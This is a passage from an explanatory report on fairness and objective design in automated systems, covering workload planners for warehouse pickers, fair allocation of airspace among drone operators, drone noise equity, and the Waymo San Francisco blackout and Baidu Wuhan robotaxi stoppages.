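Gaboleiro and colleagues propose a planner that first finds the largest number of tasks the pickers can complete in their working time. Among the plans that reach this number, it then chooses the one with the smallest gap between the heaviest and lightest loads. It therefore never gives up a task to make the loads more equal. The company wanted to avoid daily loads of around 12,000 kg, but the planner has no rule against them and would assign 12,000 kg to every picker if maximum output required it.

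An equal share could also be too heavy for some of these workers. Of the 1,092 people in the company's logistics operation, 519 had a limited capacity for work at some point between 2017 and 2024, most often because of lower-back problems. A planner could give each picker a personal limit Lₖ and require Wₖ ≤ Lₖ before it maximizes output. The pickers' limits would then determine how much work the warehouse could accept.

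### A test with workers at an online grocer

Vermin, Abbink and Schulte (2023), in *Bi-Objective Job-Shop Scheduling Considering Human Fatigue in Cobotic Order Picking Systems*, came closer to personal limits and tried their schedules with real workers. They worked with an online grocer whose conveyors bring boxes to picking stations. Their planner decides who picks each item, at which station and when, and minimizes

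x(C − C₀)/C₀ + (1 − x)(E − E₀)/E₀.

C is the time when the last order is finished, and E is the most energy any one worker spends. C₀ and E₀ are the best values the planner finds for C and E when it optimizes each one alone. The weight x sets the balance between C and E. With x = 0.5, finishing 1% later is acceptable if it lowers E by more than 1%.

The planner also schedules rest after each pick, depending on the item and the worker. To calculate this, it estimates the rate at which each person can acceptably spend energy. For men, the formula in kilocalories per minute is

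0.0016 × (60 − 0.55 × age) × body weight in kg.

An 80 kg man could burn 5.9 kilocalories a minute at age 25 but only 3.5 at age 60. Giving a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old of that weight the same load in kilograms would therefore strain the older man much more.

In 53% of the simulated cases, the planner could improve the distribution of fatigue by a percentage more than four times as large as the loss in productivity. In the grocer's real operation, however, the schedules brought no clear benefit in measured or perceived fatigue. The estimates of energy use also typically differed from heart-rate measurements by 2.2 kilocalories a minute, almost as much as the difference between the two men's limits. Vermin and colleagues concluded that their fatigue model was unfit for use.

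Sharing work fairly may still be useful despite this result, since a planner with a poor measure of fatigue may have balanced the wrong thing. But the result is a reason to be cautious about gains found in simulation. Kilograms are easier to record than fatigue, but they don't account for lifting height, twisting or walking. Nobody has shown that the more equal loads in Smit's simulation would leave pickers less tired.

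Vermin and colleagues suggest that the planner could use heart-rate readings directly. *Human Aspects in Collaborative Order Picking* describes a similar idea, in which robots use sensor data on workers' stress to learn when to assign an order and when to give a short break. Either method would require an employer to monitor workers' bodies throughout the shift, which some workers would reasonably object to.

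### Newer planners for shared warehouses

In April 2024, Smit and colleagues wrote that their industrial partner was implementing the method. There seems to be no public account of the outcome, and no study that directly extends their experiment.

More recent planners for people and robots mostly address problems other than fair workload. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) balances conflicting operational goals when assigning storage boxes to human and robotic stations. In its model, human stations can handle any item, while robotic stations can handle only some. Its method comes from research on learning under constraints, so a designer could probably add a limit on each person's load. *CARVS* (2026) plans around congestion in warehouses where people pick and pack. It assumes that robots and people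 don't collide, because the robots detect people reliably and workers can easily step aside.

Planners can also use differences between workers to raise output. *Human-Centric Order Picking*, a study with a large e-commerce company, predicts how quickly and consistently each picker works so that the software can assign robots more efficiently. But software that sends more robots to the fastest pickers could also give them the heaviest workloads, unless another part of the objective prevents this.

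### Who chose the balance

In all four main studies, researchers decided what to measure and how to compare it with output. Workers mostly supplied data.

| Study | How output and burden were balanced | What workers contributed | Test outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | The software tried many weights, and a manager would choose among the results | Picking records | Partner was implementing it in 2024, with no public results |
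| Matsui | A fixed rule put the highest cost first | Nothing, since the tests had no workers | None |
| Gaboleiro and colleagues | Output came first, in line with the company's wish to maintain performance | Records of their loads | None for the planner, which ran on generated data |
| Vermin and colleagues | The researchers used an adjustable weight | Heart-rate data and reports of their own fatigue | Yes, with no clear benefit |

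Smit and colleagues consulted people at the company about the length of the robots' lists and the delays that pickers face. They don't describe asking pickers whether total weight was the right measure, or how much speed the warehouse should give up for equal loads. Their set of controllers would make these questions fairly easy to discuss, since pickers and managers could compare the finishing times and loads under each one. Pickers could also raise concerns that the simulation leaves out. Someone with a sore back might want fewer heavy packs, and someone working for a bonus might object to a planner that sends the quick picks to others.

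## Dividing airspace fairly among drone operators

The pickers in those studies shared an employer, who had at least some interest in all of them. Delivery drones over a city often belong to competing companies, so when traffic software delays one company's drone, the time saved may go to a rival.

European law settles most conflicts between drones first come, first served, which favors companies that can file their flight plans early. Other rules may be fairer with little loss of efficiency. In simulated traffic over Toulouse, Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues more than halved the number of times one drone lost its place to another, without raising the total cost of delay (*Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Air Traffic Flow Management*, 2021).

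### Removing conflicts before takeoff

Before a flight, the operator files a plan with the drone's route and timing. Software reserves blocks of airspace around the route, each for a set period, and compares them with the blocks that other flights have reserved. If two blocks overlap in space and time, one flight must leave later, take another route or stay on the ground. The industry calls this strategic deconfliction. It resembles multi-agent path finding, except that no single company controls all the drones.

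Such overlaps are already common in places. The delivery company Flytrex counted nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlapped with other operators' flights, according to a press release in sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the drone company Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree on how much to rely on strategic deconfliction, which resolves conflicts before flight, versus dynamic deconfliction, which resolves them during flight.

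If software approves flight plans in the order they arrive, a company that inspects farmland can book its flights weeks ahead. A company that delivers hot meals learns about an order minutes before takeoff and gets whatever airspace is left. The meal company doesn't really have the same chance to be first, although *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people in the industry consider the rule fair because they think every operator does. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025) warns that early filers could monopolize busy airspace. They would also have a reason to book flights they might never make, unless there were a penalty for cancelling.

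### Eleven flights for one corridor

Suppose a corridor takes one flight a minute. Operator A has filed ten flights for noon, and operator B then files one, also for noon. The flights leave one a minute from 12:00 to 12:10, so the total delay is 0 + 1 + … + 10 = 55 minutes in any order, but B waits between 0 and 10 minutes depending on its place in the order.

| B's place in line | B's delay, minutes | A's total delay, minutes | A's average delay, minutes |
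|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 54 | 5.4 |
| Sixth | 5 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Last | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |

First come, first served puts B last. Minimizing total delay doesn't determine where B should go, because the total is the same for all eleven places. Minimizing the longest delay doesn't either, because some flight always waits 10 minutes. The spread of delays across flights is also the same. The orders differ only in which company bears the delays, so the software has to track each operator's delays separately.

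Even then, somebody has to choose a rule. Putting B's one flight sixth gives both operators an average delay of 5 minutes. If the operators took turns, B would go first or second, which seems generous to B. Taking turns would also encourage A to split its flights among ten subsidiaries. And delay matters more for some flights than others. If B's drone carries a defibrillator and A's carry lunch, few people would object to B going first.

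### Two measures of a fair schedule

Most routes cross several busy sectors, so a drone's delays can add up. If a drone has to join the back of a 3-minute line at one sector and a 5-minute line at the next, it could wait 8 minutes or more, while drones that cross only one of those sectors wait much less. Chin and colleagues at MIT and Airbus therefore tested two measures of fairness for whole routes.

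The first measure counts reversals, which occur when one drone should reach a sector before another but arrives after it. Reversals matter to a company whose flights depend on one another, for example if one drone brings a package to a warehouse and another takes it to the customer.

The second measure, time-order deviation, counts any delay beyond what a drone would have if only the most congested place on its route were busy. That baseline is 5 minutes for the drone above, so if it waits 8 minutes, its time-order deviation is 3 minutes.

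Neither measure settles the corridor example, because the operators requested noon for all eleven flights. No order reverses the schedule, and time-order deviation depends on how the software breaks the tie. The measures become useful when the requested arrival times differ.

The optimizer then combines delay and fairness in a weighted sum. With reversals as the fairness measure and the same weight for every operator, it minimizes

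Σ(g^(1+ε) + αa^(1+ε)) + λR,

where g is a flight's delay on the ground, a is its delay in the air, R is the number of reversals, and λ is the weight on each one. A minute in the air uses more energy, so it costs α times as much as a minute on the ground. The small exponent ε favors sharing delay. With ε = 0.05, two delays of 2 minutes cost 4.14 in total, while one delay of 4 minutes costs 4.29.

### Fairer schedules over Toulouse

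Airbus supplied the simulated traffic. Four operators have warehouses on the edge of Toulouse and deliver packages to random places around the city. The planner divides the sky into sectors 1 kilometer square and 65 meters high, each holding one drone at a time. Each drone has a 20-minute battery, which limits how long it can wait in the air. The simulation sets α to 3 and covers only the outbound flights.

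With 25 flights an hour from each warehouse, penalizing reversals had these effects:

| Weight on each reversal (λ) | Reversals per flight | Delay cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.86 |

The first 57% reduction in reversals did not raise the delay cost, because several schedules can have the same delay cost, as every order does in the corridor. Avoiding most of the remaining reversals raised it by 19%. With about 100 flights in the simulation, that is roughly 1.5 minutes of ground delay for each of those last 20 reversals. A company whose flights depend on one another might accept that delay, but others would probably prefer to leave sooner.

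The two measures also conflict. Penalizing reversals raised average time-order deviation by up to 17%, because the planner sometimes held a drone for a long time to keep it in order. Penalizing time-order deviation had less effect on reversals, though it sometimes reduced them. It also made the deviations more even across flights, lowering their standard deviation by 27% at a weight of 2.

Another practical advantage of time-order deviation is that raising its weight past a certain point doesn't change the schedule, so a regulator who sets the weight too high does limited damage. When the weight is on reversals instead, raising it makes the planner keep adding delay to remove the last few. Chin and colleagues therefore suggest that time-order deviation may be the better measure in practice.

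These results are weaker evidence of fairness among companies than they seem. In the main tests, all four operators had the same preferences and weights, which Chin and colleagues describe as effectively equivalent to having one operator. The planner added up reversals across all flights, so it could halve the total and still leave one small company with most of the remaining reversals. An operator would need to see its own share of the delay to know whether the new schedule was fair to it.

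### Late filers and strong preferences

The same team also tested a planner that doesn't know every flight in advance. The planner collected requests for 5 or 15 minutes, then planned each batch together. With 5-minute batches, for example, operators had to file before 6:05 for flights leaving between 6:05 and 6:10. Filing order within a batch didn't matter, so B could compete equally with A as long as it filed before the deadline.

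Shorter batches suit companies that can't file early, but they gave the planner fewer ways to rearrange flights. Delay costs were higher with 5-minute batches than with 15-minute ones, and by far the highest when the planner scheduled one flight at a time, which also produced much more time-order deviation. Immediate first-come, first-served approval also handles requests one at a time, so it probably wastes airspace as well as favoring early filers.

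If a batch system makes a drone that files just after the deadline wait for the next batch, it adds a delay unrelated to traffic. Chin and colleagues suggest planning such flights individually around the ones already scheduled, which avoids this delay but gives up some fairness.

In another set of tests, two operators had different fairness weights. When both used time-order deviation, the first operator's deviation fell if its weight was higher than the second's and rose if its weight was lower. Operators would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much fairness matters to them, a problem Chin and colleagues left to future research. Both operators did better when the one with the weaker preference had most of the flights. A small company's strong preference is easy to accommodate, but a dominant company with a strong preference can shape the schedule in ways that hurt everyone else.

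### Making priority claims costly

The obvious remedy for late filers is to let operators mark urgent flights. If the mark is free, though, every operator can put it on every flight, and the planner learns nothing. *A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management*, from the Technical University of Madrid, makes operators pay for priority with a limited supply of tokens. It works as follows:

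1. A central service gives each operator tokens for several priority classes. The tokens expire, and operators can't sell them.
2. The operator files a flight plan in one of the classes and pledges enough tokens to cover it.
3. The system records the plan but delays its decision until an agreed time before takeoff, when most competing plans have arrived.
4. Plans in higher classes get airspace first. Within a class, the flight with the earlier takeoff time wins, regardless of when its operator filed.

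Suppose the tokens let A and B each mark two noon flights as urgent. B would then compete with only two of A's ten flights and would wait at most 2 minutes in the corridor. A could use its tokens on unimportant flights, but it would have none left for the important ones. Both companies therefore have a reason to be honest about which flights are urgent, and neither has to explain its business to a regulator.

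The number of tokens a flight needs depends on how much airspace it reserves and for how long. If o is the reserved volume multiplied by time, and V is the amount that one token covers, the flight needs o/V tokens. If each token covers 10 million cubic-meter-seconds, reserving 2 million cubic meters takes 12 tokens for 60 seconds, or 6 tokens for 30 seconds. An operator could also save tokens by reserving too small a margin around its drone, so the minimum margin has to be a constraint that applies no matter how many tokens an operator spends.

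In simulations, the Madrid researchers used tokens to favor particular kinds of operators or to keep flights away from congested areas. They judged fairness by the share of each operator's flights that won approval, because some flights, such as those to film an event, are useless if they leave late. A drawback of their system is that early planners wouldn't know until shortly before takeoff whether they could fly, though they might get an estimate of their chances.

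The Madrid researchers also deliberately leave the main question of fairness, how many tokens each operator should get, to regulators. If operators get tokens in proportion to their flights, A gets ten times as many as B. If every company gets the same number, A again has a reason to split into subsidiaries.

An auction would use money instead. Suppose each minute of delay costs A $2 per flight, and B must pay $2 for every flight it overtakes to cover the delay it causes. Moving from last to first would save B 10 minutes and cost it $20. If B values a minute at $5, it saves $50 and should pay. If B values a minute at only $1, claiming that its flight is urgent would cost it $20 to save $10. The same rule has to apply to A. If A exaggerated its costs to keep B last, it would have to pay for B's delay, which is $50 in the first case, to avoid a loss of only $20.

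Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. A company acting alone does best by making honest claims, but companies can still cheat the mechanism by coordinating their claims. It also measures importance by willingness to pay, and a clinic sending blood samples may have less to spend than a restaurant chain. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* explains that some people see auctions as fair because only the bids matter, while others see them as unfair because operators' budgets differ widely.

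Selling whole corridors would be simpler than pricing each flight. One of the earlier proposals the Madrid researchers review would auction exclusive rights to parts of the airspace. But if A won the noon corridor, B couldn't use it at any time without A's permission.

### Who goes first under European and US rules

International bodies have made equitable access to airspace a goal but have not specified how to achieve it. Gopalakrishnan (2021), in *Fairness in 3D Urban Transportation*, quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's statement that the rules and priorities for such access "must be developed".

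The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) sets the European Union's rule for conflicting flight requests. It has applied since January 2023 in zones that member states designate as U-space, where drones may fly only with the support of digital traffic services. Under the current text (European Commission, 2026), a certified service provider may approve a flight only if it doesn't intersect any other authorized flight in space and time. Special operations, such as medical flights, come first. Between two requests with the same priority, the earlier one takes precedence. The provider may offer the other operator an alternative, so in the corridor, B would probably get 12:10.

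The regulation also requires that operators have nondiscriminatory access to common information about the airspace, including data of the same quality and speed. Service providers must handle traffic data without discrimination, which matters because an operator can act as its own provider. These duties stop A from hiding information or slowing B's requests. They don't help if B has the same information but gets its customer's order later than A does. The Madrid system would require a change to the law, since it postpones decisions that providers now make as requests arrive.

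By early December 2026, the United States had not finished its equivalent, Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House had been reviewing the final rule since July 10 and that the legal deadline was December 7. The final rule may differ from the proposal that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in August 2025.

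The most disputed part of the proposal, described in an FAA notice from January 2026, would give drones a presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. Drones would still have to yield to an aircraft that broadcasts its position. They would also have to yield near airports and heliports during arrivals and departures, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

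A small private plane without a transmitter would therefore have to yield to a drone in much of the remaining airspace. The rule gives the plane's owner a reason to buy a transmitter, but until then the pilot has to spot a small drone in time. This raises a safety problem as well as the question of who should pay. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January, and Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

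For traffic between drones, the proposal relies on companies called automated data service providers. According to an FAA fact sheet, they could keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. A drone operator could hire such a provider or become one, as in Europe. The FAA would approve the providers and require their services to meet industry consensus standards. Whether A or B goes first could therefore depend as much on a technical standard as on the regulation, so it would be important for small operators to have a say in writing the standard. The main existing standard, ASTM F3548-21, would need an extension to support priority classes like those in the Madrid system.

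### Noise for the people underneath

A schedule that treats every operator fairly can still send all the traffic over one neighborhood, because it doesn't account for the people on the ground who hear the drones. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (2024) describes an optimizer that does. It plans air taxi and cargo traffic over a city, weighing the demand it serves against noise and energy use. It can limit the number of flights, send them higher or route them over places where other noise masks theirs. The objective also includes fairness, both in whose demand the system serves and in who hears the noise. The researchers tested it on a model of Austin, Texas.

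Spreading drone noise evenly between districts can increase the total amount that people hear. Suppose 100 drones a day can fly over either district X, with 1,000 residents, or district Y, with 5,000, and that residents hear every drone that flies over their district. If all the drones fly over X, each of its residents hears 100 flights a day, for a total of 100,000 across both districts. If half fly over each district, the total rises to 300,000.

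| Plan | Flights over X | Flights over Y | Most flights any resident hears | Flights heard, summed over residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All over X | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 300,000 |
| All over Y | 0 | 100 | 100 | 500,000 |

An optimizer that minimizes total exposure sends every drone over X, so the people there bear all the noise. Splitting flights evenly halves the burden on the worst-off residents but triples total exposure. The result also depends on how the designer measures noise. Halving the number of equally loud flights lowers the average sound level by only 3 decibels, so the people in X might notice little improvement while 5,000 others get a new source of noise.

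Routing drones where existing noise masks them raises a similar difficulty. A drone above a highway adds little to what people nearby already hear, so an objective that counts only added annoyance favors that route. But those residents may already live with the most noise in the city. If the objective instead considers each person's total noise, the fairer route may be over a quiet suburb, where more people would notice each drone.

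A city could put some of this into practice with the Madrid token system, which can charge more tokens for some areas and times than for others. If the price of flying over X rose with each flight, operators would start to use Y once X became expensive. But a price only discourages flights, so a company with an urgent delivery and plenty of tokens could still fly over X at night.

EU member states can also protect residents with a constraint, by creating zones for privacy or environmental reasons and restricting which drones enter them. But closing one district to drones moves the flights to neighboring ones, so limiting the number of flights over each district would spread the noise more evenly than closing a few.

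## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

A driverless taxi that stops in the wrong place can hold up a bus or an ambulance. On December 20, 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stood at dark traffic lights in San Francisco while they waited for remote workers to respond. On March 31, 2026, about 100 cars belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan after a system failure.

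The San Francisco stoppage was mainly a problem of objectives, because each car followed a cautious rule that didn't account for how many other cars were sending requests for help. In Wuhan, the main problem was reliability, since something the cars depended on seems to have broken down.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

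Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Most crossings seem to have gone well, since the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The trouble came from the requests that cars sometimes send to a remote worker to confirm that they can cross safely. A car that sends a request waits until somebody answers.

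The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transit agency filed together with the fire, police and emergency departments. The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
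| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a stopped Waymo car |
| 5:32 PM | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or bring them back |
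| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. During the building fire, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to keep away from the area.

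Slow responses to the cars' requests can't explain all three cases of a car blocking an emergency crew. The car at the substation was already in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so it probably stopped for another reason.

### Counting stops and counting cars

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, though some of those cars were parked out of the way.

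The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the same event. It appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, so each stopped about twice on average.

Waymo objects that not all of the stops were related to dark signals, and says the total may include stops caused by erratic drivers, heavy traffic or a stationary vehicle ahead. This is fair, since a car caught in a traffic jam hasn't necessarily caused it. The state's definition covers only stops in which a car can't continue without outside help, but Waymo says it can't be certain the help was always necessary unless an expert reviews each stop.

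The count also doesn't include how long the cars were stopped. The total would be about 53 hours if every stop lasted two minutes, and about 266 hours if the average was ten. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complains that Waymo did not disclose the durations, the number of requests, or the response times. It adds that stops of under two minutes can also cause long backups when the lights are out. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo again declined to give the durations or the ratio of remote workers to cars.

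The city's records point to a real effect but far fewer incidents. The city identified 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked city transit vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes. These reports are surely incomplete, because city workers had more urgent work than filing them. But the blackout would have caused chaos even without robotaxis, and the city says it can't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

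### How a queue of cautious cars grows

A fleet can get stuck even when each car behaves sensibly. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 cars are on the road, each requests help after every 10 minutes of driving, and remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, more than the workers could handle. The queue therefore grows until 100 cars are waiting and 400 are moving, because 400 moving cars send exactly 40 requests a minute.

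More generally, with N cars, T minutes of driving between requests and m answers a minute, the number of cars waiting is about

W = N − mT,

or close to zero if mT is larger than N.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 500 | Almost none | Very short |
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 300 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 400 | 10 |

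The queue appears abruptly. Cars hardly wait if they drive at least 12.5 minutes between requests, but each minute below that adds 40 standing cars. This fits Waymo's account, in which the cars managed for about five hours and then ran into trouble within an hour. Waymo doesn't explain why requests rose at about 5 PM, but nightfall or heavier traffic may have made more intersections hard to judge.

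A larger fleet would make matters worse. If the company added 100 cars with the same staff and 10 minutes between requests, the number moving would stay at 400 and the number waiting would double to 200.

On a normal day, asking for confirmation takes a car little time and may prevent a crash, so it is a sensible rule for one car. But during a surge, while the workers are fully busy, each answer lets some car drive for another 10 minutes, so an unnecessary request loses the fleet about 10 minutes of driving. The car that sends it waits for only 2.5 of those minutes, and other cars lose the rest. Bus passengers stuck behind the stopped cars lose time too.

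This looks like what Pan and colleagues, writing about flawed traffic rewards, called a scope error. The rule accounts for the risk to one car at one intersection but not for the rest of the street. This is partly an inference, because Waymo has not published the rule, but the company's explanation supports it. Waymo wrote that it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and is now adjusting them to suit its current scale.

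### Cars that block one another

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspected a queueing problem before Waymo confirmed the backlog. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that companies often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, and that these can cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The taxi workers' filing includes a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars lined up on one street. If a worker answers the fifth car in such a line before the first, the fifth car still can't move. Suppose a fifth of all answers in the example go to blocked cars that have to request help again. That leaves 32 useful answers a minute, so 320 cars keep moving and the number waiting rises from 100 to 180.

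A better system would start with the car at the front of each line. But it would have to identify which car is blocking which, and Smith suggests this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

Smith is also concerned about what the industry considers a safe stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the main industry standard to set minimum requirements for that state. A car that waits for help in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably isn't Level 4, the label for cars that need no human to take over. Smith would call it Level 3, the label for cars that still rely on a person as a backup.

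### Should Waymo have stopped earlier?

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed Waymo's management more than its cars. He told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. He also worried that thousands of robotaxis might block the roads after an earthquake.

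An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but suspending service doesn't clear the streets immediately, because the cars still have to go somewhere and may need help on the way. Suppose each of the 500 cars needs 30 minutes to reach its depot and sends a request every 5 minutes. The staff would need 75 minutes to answer all 3,000 requests. If each car instead parks at the nearest suitable curb and needs only one more answer, the staff can finish in 12.5 minutes. Requests from returning cars may be why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

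Waymo says it told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves. The best time to pull cars over is before a queue forms, when they can still reach a parking space without much help.

Koopman's explanation is compatible with a flawed rule in the cars. The number of waiting cars depends on how often cars send requests and how many requests the company can answer, so Waymo could have worked on either. But extra staff would be expensive. If each car normally sends a request every 20 minutes but sends one every 5 minutes in a blackout, the company needs to answer four times as many, and most of the extra workers would have little to do on other days.

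### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix is to reduce how often its cars send requests about dead signals. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests, so staff can react sooner. At the hearing, Waymo described more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and a system for prioritizing problems.

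The blackout marking addresses the cause of the December queue. In the example, if it raised the interval between requests from 5 minutes to 15, the queue would almost disappear without any new staff. But both this fix and the alert are designed for dead traffic signals. After an earthquake, cars might send just as many requests about rubble, smoke or closed roads. Under a more general rule, cars would find a parking space whenever the queue for help got too long, whatever they were asking about.

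Fewer confirmations could also mean more mistakes. The taxi workers cite an observer who saw Waymo cars drive through dark intersections without stopping. That is only an anecdote, but the public can't judge how much safety the checks provided without figures on how often remote workers tell a car to wait. Waymo may well be right that it needs fewer checks, since it had much more driving experience in 2025 than when it introduced them.

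### New duties for robotaxi companies in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the CPUC regulates their passenger services. Both said they were looking into the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules for all driverless cars. The rules would address some of the problems from the December blackout, but they also carry out an older state law, AB 1777. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces the main duties, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) give details.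 The right-hand column below is an inference from what happened in December.

| Rule | Likely effect in another blackout |
|---|---|
| Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds | Dispatchers would no longer spend an hour on hold |
| Officials may close an area electronically, and companies must direct their fleets out within two minutes | Moving cars would leave, but cars waiting for help might not be able to |
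| Companies must explain to first responders how to remove a car from the road | Crews could clear a street faster, but would still have to do the work |
| Police may issue notices for traffic violations, and companies must respond within 72 hours | None on the day, though a record of violations could influence the company later |

The emergency duties took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping score might be enough to motivate it.

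None of these rules limits how many cars may wait for remote help at once, so a company could answer every ambulance crew within 30 seconds while 300 of its cars were stopped in the road.

San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to have companies write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them, and update them as their fleets grow. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stops. Updating the plans as fleets grow makes sense because once the remote staff are fully busy, every additional car makes the queue for help longer.

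So far, the CPUC has done less than the city wanted. In May 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August, in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they approved the company's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that broader policy belonged in a separate proceeding. In that proceeding, which is still open, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on mass stoppages.

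### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 PM on March 31, 2026, that cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, while other estimates start at about 80. Some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

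Police said nobody was hurt. But several drivers rear-ended other vehicles because they couldn't avoid the stopped cars in time, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技.

Passengers' experiences of the emergency service varied widely. One reached an employee within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and she or he called customer service more than 20 times before anybody answered. A help service designed for one stranded car at a time can fail when 100 cars need it at once, and Waymo's hotline also failed this way.

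The only official explanation is a preliminary police finding of a "system failure". City officials promised to publish the results of their investigation, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in early September that the public still had no details of the cause or the repairs.

Most of the available evidence points to lost communication. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the most likely explanation. 凤凰网科技 states more firmly that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop. It doesn't name a source, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

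### Shared faults and the choice of where to stop

If that explanation is right, changing how often the cars asked for help would not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage. Adding remote workers would not have helped either, since they could not have connected to the cars. The fleet would have needed a reliable connection or a way to operate without one.

Faults of this kind are easy to miss in ordinary safety statistics. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down in any given hour, independently of the others. On average, one car stops per hour, and the chance that 100 stop together is practically zero. If a server fault that stops all 1,000 cars also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any hour, the average rises by only a tenth of a car per hour, but the fault blocks the whole city about once every 14 months. An operator that watches only the average would hardly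 notice this risk. It could prepare by rehearsing faults that hit every vehicle at once.

The Wuhan failure still involved a decision about objectives, because somebody apparently decided that a car without a connection should stop in its lane. Stopping at once makes sense if the car's own cameras or brakes have failed. If it has lost only its connection, it can probably still detect the road well enough to reach the shoulder or a side street. Designers could set a strict order of priority: avoid a collision, then leave the traffic lane, then stop as soon as possible. If stopping came second, a car with working cameras and brakes would halt in its lane on an elevated road even with a shoulder a short drive ahead.

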